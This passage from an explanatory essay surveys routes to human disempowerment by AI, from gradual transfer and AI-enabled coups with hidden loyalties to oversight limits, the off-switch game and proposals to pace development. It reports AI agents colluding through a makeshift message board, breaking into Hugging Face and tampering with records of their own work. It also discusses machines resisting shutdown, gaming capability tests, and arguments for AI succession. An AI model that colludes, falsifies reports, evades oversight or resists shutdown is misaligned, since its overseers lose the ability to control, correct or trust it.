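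Some oil-rich states already get most of their money from oil rather than their citizens' work, and give those citizens little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still is. Representative institutions can apparently survive after a government stops needing taxes, though the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army.

People could also lose influence for a while and then win it back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. That could happen while people were numerous, prosperous and still formally in charge. Formal authority can long outlast influence. In Britain, every new law still needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

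*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how people might become unable to take power back from machines. Institutions begin to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to machines. People then lose the ability to make those decisions, until nobody can challenge them. At that point the machines hold power, regardless of who has legal authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect such a decline in control until they had already given up their authority.

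### Whether people would let it happen

Davidson doubts that the economic changes would disempower everybody. Even if human labour became worthless, people would still own land, companies and machines, and AI systems that earned no wages would produce income for their owners. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could keep adding copies as long as each copy earned more than it cost to run, which would push those wages down to the cost of computing. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects wealth to stay in human hands but become very concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital.

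This answer relies heavily on the state. Property is secure only if courts and police protect it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would no longer need most of the people it was protecting. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a living by working, but she couldn't if her work were worthless.

Davidson also thinks human customers would limit how far culture drifts, because they would decide what sold and copy people who were visibly doing well. However, culture also shapes what customers want. If machines produced nearly all culture, people might freely choose things they would have rejected a generation earlier.

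His objection is more convincing for presidents and the heads of AI companies, who have a strong motive to keep their power and the means to do so. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose power. Davidson guesses that if engineers solve the technical problem of alignment, so that machines do what their developers intend, it is about ten times less likely that all humans will lose power than that either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned machines will occur.

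Davidson then tries to make the best case for the other side. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who object to this use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Truthful advice is available in this world, but most people don't want it. His argument about presidents and company heads therefore assumes they would choose advisers willing to give them bad news.

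Since the change would be slow, Davidson thinks people could deal with the problems as they appeared, with help from better AI. This seems right for problems that are easy to see, such as mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about a slow decline in people's ability to judge a machine's advice, because they would need that ability to notice the decline.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters have already demanded rules on AI through their union. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI differently, which makes a single worldwide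 outcome less likely.

These examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed them, and a gradual transfer of power to machines would remove that leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before people have lost much of their leverage.

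Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. This break might well come early. Fear of machines could bring strikes, new political movements or violent conflict even if the machines never became superintelligent.

### Rule by a few people

Davidson is more worried about people who use machines to take power. In a 2025 report, he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how such AI-enabled coups could happen.

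A dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and they can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but key units would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI could remove this check on rulers by doing the work they now need people to do.

Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025) covers three kinds of coup. Plotters could use AI to subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Developers could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve a ministry but obeyed one person when it mattered.

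Suppose 1,000 soldiers receive an order, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 0.004%. If the order goes instead to 1,000 copies of one program that has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance is 99%, because the copies all obey or all refuse. The comparison exaggerates the protection that human soldiers give, since soldiers influence one another and a coup can survive a few refusals. Identical behavior could also protect people, because a program that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every copy.

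The machines would be instruments in such a coup, and the people giving the orders would hold the power. Those people would be taking a large risk, because they would have to trust a system capable of overthrowing a government, with few others able to check it. If the system was less loyal than they thought, it could take power itself. This risk might deter only careful plotters.

Other institutions would have AI too, and could use it to look for secret loyalties. This would help more if there were many independent systems. If one company's model ran inside the army, the ministries and the newspapers, a loyalty hidden in that model would be present in all of them. And if AI did most of the company's research, only a few employees might be able to notice it. An elected leader could act with much less secrecy, because replacing officials with software can look like an ordinary way to save money.

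Rule by a few might also last longer than dictatorships do now. Dictators die, and their deputies quarrel over who comes next. Machines could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, and it would then be hard to name any living person who held power.

### Why owners might not be safe either

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that the rich could lose their position too. In his thought experiment, engineers have managed to give superintelligent machines the goals they intended, and governments interfere very little with markets. Competition favours the firms that grow fastest, and growth depends on the earnings a firm keeps:

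retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Firms can therefore grow faster by reducing anything they subtract from output. Machines would replace senior managers and other key decision-makers, though Pueyo thinks firms might keep human workers for some jobs if scarce materials made machines expensive. Firms that paid profits to people would lose out to firms that had no effective owners or belonged to other firms. Owners might once have been useful for deciding where to invest, but automated systems already accounted for between half and two-thirds of American share trading when Pueyo wrote. He calls the role of people who would still receive profits "parasitic", and adds that shareholders have no equivalent of the fast reproduction that lets parasites in nature survive.

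The strength of this pressure depends on how much owners take out of their firms. The table compares firms that all earn 20% a year on their capital and reinvest whatever they don't pay to their owners.

| Share of earnings paid to owners | Growth per year | Size after 50 years, relative to a firm that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% |
| One-twentieth | 19% | 66% |
| Half | 10% | 1.3% |

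Owners who take half of their firm's earnings become insignificant, but those who take a twentieth still have a firm two-thirds the size of its most ruthless competitor. Very rich people can live well on much less than a twentieth of the earnings.

Reinvested earnings still belong to a firm's owners. Amazon grew for more than twenty years without paying a dividend, and that growth made its founder one of the richest people in the world. Pueyo's conclusion therefore depends on firms that no person effectively owns. Such firms could appear if, for example, a founder left a company to a foundation run by machines. But human owners would have strong reasons to buy them up or have them banned.

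Pueyo doubts that governments could stop the process. They compete with one another in a global market, people depend on computers in every part of life, and lawmakers may find it very hard to define the software they want to prohibit. He thinks a point of no return could come well before superintelligence. He also finds some hope in the argument, because rich and powerful people who believed it would have a selfish reason to support change. They have much less reason to support it if Davidson is right that owners would keep their power.

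### Slow adoption and lasting institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor deny that people are about to lose control by any of these routes. They argue that AI will change society through the same slow stages as earlier inventions, with people and organisations still in control. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and expect the main effects to take decades. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

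Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference also called *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with programming. Researchers invent language models, companies turn them into products such as code editors, individuals use these to make simple apps, and eventually software becomes extremely personalised. Later stages can be slow even if the models improve quickly, because people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because their owners had to redesign the buildings.

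Poor reliability can also hold back adoption. A paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose two AI agents each get 90% of tasks right. One always fails on the same recognisable kind of task, so a firm can give those tasks to people and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails unpredictably, so somebody has to check everything it does. The first agent would save the firm far more work.

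In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. American productivity growth shows no clear break, as one would expect if most firms were still learning to use AI. Software maintainers also objected to many AI-written fixes that had passed their tests, which shows that good test scores don't translate directly into useful work.

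Anthropic reports that Claude already leads part of the company's research. AI laboratories can adopt AI unusually easily because their staff know the tools, most of their work is already on computers, and mistakes in code are often quick to find. Hospitals and courts have none of these advantages. But an intelligence explosion would start in a laboratory, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against one.

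Power could still pass gradually to machines if adoption were slow. Countries took decades to adopt electricity, and now none could give it up. They still control it because a power grid makes no decisions about them. A system that spread just as slowly but did make such decisions could leave them much less choice. Slow adoption in most of the economy would not prevent a coup either, since the plotters would only need AI in the army or a few government offices.

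In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they state a worldview that is almost tautological. They say that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, and that theirs is worth stating because it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview. That is a fair defence of publishing the essay, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because adoption figures can't refute it if both fast and slow adoption can count as normal.

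*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true of many readers, it is not a reason to think the essay is wrong. The essay's prediction about the pace of change outside the laboratories has held up well so far. But its prediction that people will stay in control needs separate evidence, because institutions can adopt a technology slowly and still become unable to do without it.

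### How much growth each route needs

Only seizure of power by one system depends on an intelligence explosion. Gradual transfer and rule by a few people depend on what machines can eventually do, and steady progress could be enough for both. Suppose AI learned to do another 2% of today's jobs every year, with no feedback or acceleration. After fifty years it could do all of them, and governments would need people's work no more than if the change had taken five years. Both outcomes would be possible even if progress stopped at human level, provided that machines were cheap enough to replace soldiers, clerks and managers.

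Rapid progress would still increase the danger by leaving people less time to organise or change the law, and it could give one company a large enough lead to make a coup much easier. But somebody who expects AI to level off soon after matching human abilities can reasonably doubt a sudden takeover, while having very little reason to dismiss a coup or a gradual loss of influence.

| Route | How fast AI must improve | Who would hold power | Whether people could reverse it |
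|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure by one system | Fast enough to gain a large lead before others react | One machine | Probably not, once it could run its own power supply and factories |
| Gradual transfer | Any pace, if machines eventually replace most human work and decisions | Institutions that machines run, perhaps with people nominally in charge | Yes at first, but less easily as people lose income, skills and bargaining power |
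| Rule by a few people | Any pace, if machines can replace soldiers and officials; a large lead helps | A small group of people | Perhaps, if the rulers quarrel or their machines stop obeying |
| Pueyo's firms without owners | Any pace that ends in superintelligence | Automated firms | Only before society depends too heavily on them |
| AI as normal technology | Any pace in the laboratory, with slow adoption elsewhere | People and their organisations | Yes, as long as organisations can still work without the machines |

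## What human control would mean

People control a machine to the extent that they can direct, veto or take back its decisions. A country can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. The last premise of the singularity hypothesis, that people would lose control and be unable to recover it, could therefore come true in part.

### Four kinds of control

Suppose a government lets an AI system run its tax authority. The system assesses every household and company, decides whom to investigate and collects the money. People could still control it in four ways.

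| Kind of control | In the tax authority | What people need in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders | Ministers decide whom to investigate and how to value a house | Time and expertise for each decision |
| Vetoing decisions | An official cancels an assessment | The ability to tell a bad assessment from a good one |
| Withdrawing authority | The government takes the work back | Staff, records and skills to do it without the system |
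| Governing collectively | Voters and their representatives change the tax law or the rules for the system | Institutions that carry out what voters decide |

Giving orders would probably be the first form of control people gave up, because it takes the most work. After a few years, nobody in the government would tell the system how to value a particular house. But an official could still cancel an unfair assessment, the government could hire inspectors and switch the system off, and voters could elect a party that wanted lower taxes.

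Collective government can also disappear while the other three remain. If only the president had the passwords, one person would control the tax authority completely and the public wouldn't control it at all. Similarly, Chan (2026) warns that AI companies with less need for human researchers could concentrate control over AI development in fewer hands and reduce society's oversight of it.

### When a veto is empty

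A veto is useful only if the person who holds it can judge the decision. Suppose an automated system makes 10,000 tax assessments and 300 are wrong. An official who recognises 80% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly rejects 1% of the correct ones, cancels 240 bad assessments and 97 good ones. A second official, who can't follow the system's reasoning and cancels 3% at random, stops 9 bad assessments and 291 good ones. Both have the same legal power, but the second official's vetoes probably do taxpayers more harm than good.

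Good judgement doesn't help if nobody can do without the system. If the official rejects a large company's assessment and no human can work out another, the company pays nothing. The government would have the legal right to withdraw the system's authority but no practical way to do it, because it might need two years to train new inspectors and run out of money for hospitals in two months.

Even a machine designed only to benefit people might have a reason to ignore their veto. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Stuart Russell and his colleagues analyse a machine that is uncertain whether people would like its plan. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to them and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If people always judge correctly, they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so letting them decide is worth 6 on average, and the machine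 should not disable its off switch. But if they judge correctly only with probability q, letting them decide is worth 10q − 4, which is better than going ahead only when q is above 0.6.

The same difficulty affects a rule that many scientists want for AI research. In 2024 an international group proposed that AI systems should work on improving themselves or one another only if people explicitly approve and take part. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

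Figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggest how hard it could be for people to give meaningful approval to machines' work. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. If models became as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million such researchers. The paper allows for an error of about tenfold in either direction. If 5,000 people shared the checking, each would have about seven seconds for each machine's daily work, or a little over a minute at the low end of the range.

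People could check a sample or have other AI systems do the checking. The second option is already common. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) reports that Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, believes monitoring AI agents already requires AI because humans lack the capacity. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates her point. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were assigned to complete security tests in isolation from one another. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. The attack was so large that independent researchers needed AI to analyse it.

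People then have to judge the checker instead of the original system. This may be easier if the checker is simpler or comes from another developer, but it is hardly easier if the checker is a copy of the system it checks.

### Twenty years of progress in two

Institutions also need time to use whatever control they have. If AI progresses at ten times its former rate, then while lawmakers spend two years passing a law, AI will advance as much as it used to in twenty. It would be as if lawmakers had started writing an AI law in 2006, with chess programs and spam filters in mind, and then had to apply it to the systems of 2026.

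Legislation has trouble keeping up with AI even at the ordinary pace of progress. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to the draft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

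*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how soon the tenfold pace could arrive once AI does all AI research. It averages earlier estimates for three fields of AI and gets 1.40 for λ, which measures how much extra researchers add, and 1.01 for β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, which take about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

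This calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and its value for λ is above 1, which Charles Jones's model normally rules out. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, their ratio is almost the same, but progress takes about two and a half years to become ten times as fast. A law that took two years to make, started when the acceleration began, would then span just over three years of progress at the old rate. Lawmakers who waited until progress was already ten times as fast would face the full twenty, so when they start could matter more than how quickly they work.

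AI would also speed up some dangers more than the defences against them. It might help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. In computer security, attack and defence might keep pace because both are mostly digital.

One remedy is to prepare rules in advance and activate them when the evidence appears. A law could require laboratories to stop expanding automated research once progress exceeded a certain rate. Such a law might take two years to pass, but it could then be applied in a day. Lawmakers would, however, have to choose a sensible trigger years before they needed it. Governments could also use AI to work faster, but officials who handed over too much of their judgement would end up like the staff of the automated tax authority.

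Slow institutions can be useful, too. In Luuk's simulations, required approvals slowed the most capable agents most. Luuk concludes that governments should focus more on what AI systems are allowed to do and what information they can reach than on how intelligent they are. The tax system could calculate a debt instantly and still need a judge's permission to seize a house. But such checks protect people least when the work is purely digital, as most AI research is.

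### Whether people should keep control

Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, think that losing control could be a catastrophe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Bengio co-wrote, describes how it could happen. As people did less of the research, they would lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A system with harmful goals could then corrupt the design of its successors. The possible outcomes listed in the paper include the marginalization or extinction of humanity. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so being able to correct mistakes is a very good reason to keep control.

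But keeping control may require slower progress, and people die when cures are delayed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people in that position, the harm from a delay is as irreversible as any loss of control. This is a serious objection to a long general pause, but a weaker one to control itself, because people can also use machines they control to look for cures.

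Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, starting with connections between brains and computers in the 2030s. If human thought sped up as quickly as AI, people could keep up with it. The intelligence explosion paper mentions in a note that AI might help to develop such connections, but calls the idea speculative.

It isn't clear how much of the person would remain in charge. Suppose half of somebody's thinking takes place in her brain and half in a computer, and the amount the computer does doubles every year. After ten years, her brain does less than 0.1% of the thinking. If a company runs the computer, that company has more power over her than any employer or government has today. The merger might also come too late, because brain implants need years of medical trials and a software explosion might take months.

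The robotics researcher Hans Moravec accepts that machines may replace people altogether. In *Robot* (1999), he calls them humanity's children, and thinks people should give them every advantage and bow out when humans can no longer contribute. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a similar case in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*. If a machine can think, create and care about things as well as a person can, it seems arbitrary to value it less because engineers built it. Few people wish that our distant ancestors had prevented *Homo sapiens* from replacing them.

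The comparison with children leaves out a lot. Parents usually know that their children can feel happiness and pain, but nobody knows whether machines can. If they can't, the machine successors Moravec describes might fill the galaxy with industry that nobody is there to enjoy. Parents also don't normally agree to be pushed aside while they are still alive. Even someone who would welcome a wise and happy successor has no reason to welcome whichever machine happens to win.

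Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent things will eventually gain resources and power. The last step is the doubtful one, because intelligence doesn't bring power without access, property or people's cooperation. Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton for their work on machine learning, is one of the 22 authors who treat the marginalization of humanity as a catastrophe.

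Another view is that machine rule would wrong people even if it made them healthy and rich. They would live under domination, because their good lives would last only as long as the machine allowed. A taxpayer whom an automated system has always assessed correctly, but who could never have challenged a mistake, has lost no money. Her government still treats her as somebody to manage, and she has no standing to demand anything from it.

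A person with an incurable illness might reply that she would gladly give up her vote for a cure, and it would be hard to tell her she was wrong. Still, she would be giving up other people's votes too, including those of people not yet born. A country may also be able to get nearly all the benefits of automation and still be able to take the work back. For example, a tax authority could have human inspectors assess 2% of returns every year, compare their results with the system's and train new staff, though this would cost money.

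### Measuring and limiting the explosion

Bengio and 21 co-authors published the paper on 28 September 2026. The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio. According to InfoCom, they signed in a personal capacity. They do not predict an intelligence explosion, and Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider one far from certain.

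The paper recommends that governments find out how much AI research is already automated. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover the systems that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. The paper recommends collecting figures on the pace of progress and on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending figures would help economists determine whether returns to research are above 1, which they now have to estimate from poor substitutes such as counts of published authors. The paper also suggests placing auditors inside companies, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants.

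It then proposes ways to slow an explosion, such as safety requirements for further development, isolated computers for automated research and the ability to pause particular work in a data centre. A summary of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute, calls for a "speed limit on capabilities growth". Such a limit would need an agreed measure of capability. Otherwise, companies could choose a scale on which their progress looked slow, or avoid improving on the official tests while improving at everything else.

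The power to pause research is a kind of social power. The paper warns that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. An independent regulator and the right to appeal would reduce this danger, but appeals take time.

Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for later training on problems whose answers a computer can check. If the time between generations fell from 90 days to 45 and then to about 22, a regulator who visited every 90 days would at first see every generation, then every second one and finally every fourth. The regulator could tell from these figures that inspections had become too rare, even if nobody could agree on how intelligent the models were. Laboratories would have to report each kind of improvement separately, because some rounds take seconds and others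 months.

Ord also sees a danger in large jumps between public releases. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, people can learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do, but they lose that opportunity when a laboratory develops several generations of models in private.

### Pacing and its opponents

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argues that laboratories should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he doesn't want them to stop training models. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

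His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get permanent, employee-like access to each leading company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

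*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of outside access. METR found more acceleration than the company's public report suggested, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before the public could read it.

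Opponents of pacing mostly object that rivals won't slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". A country with a six-month lead can delay its next model by six months before an unpaused rival catches up. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a longer lead or the rival's agreement. He wants to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, but that makes agreement harder. Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to shut China out of AI governance.

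Elon Musk endorsed pacing but thought research was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not stop an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

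Some critics regard Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, and others think pacing is far too mild. It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive, since limits on progress could protect the companies already in front. That is a reason for someone outside those companies to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

The American government has so far chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on superintelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor may discover problems that executives would have missed or hidden. But a company that ignores the auditor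 breaks no law, so the public gains information but cannot block the company's decisions.

In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold back a dangerous one, so building AI is not like rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. Unlike the accord, a legal requirement would still apply to a company that changed its mind.
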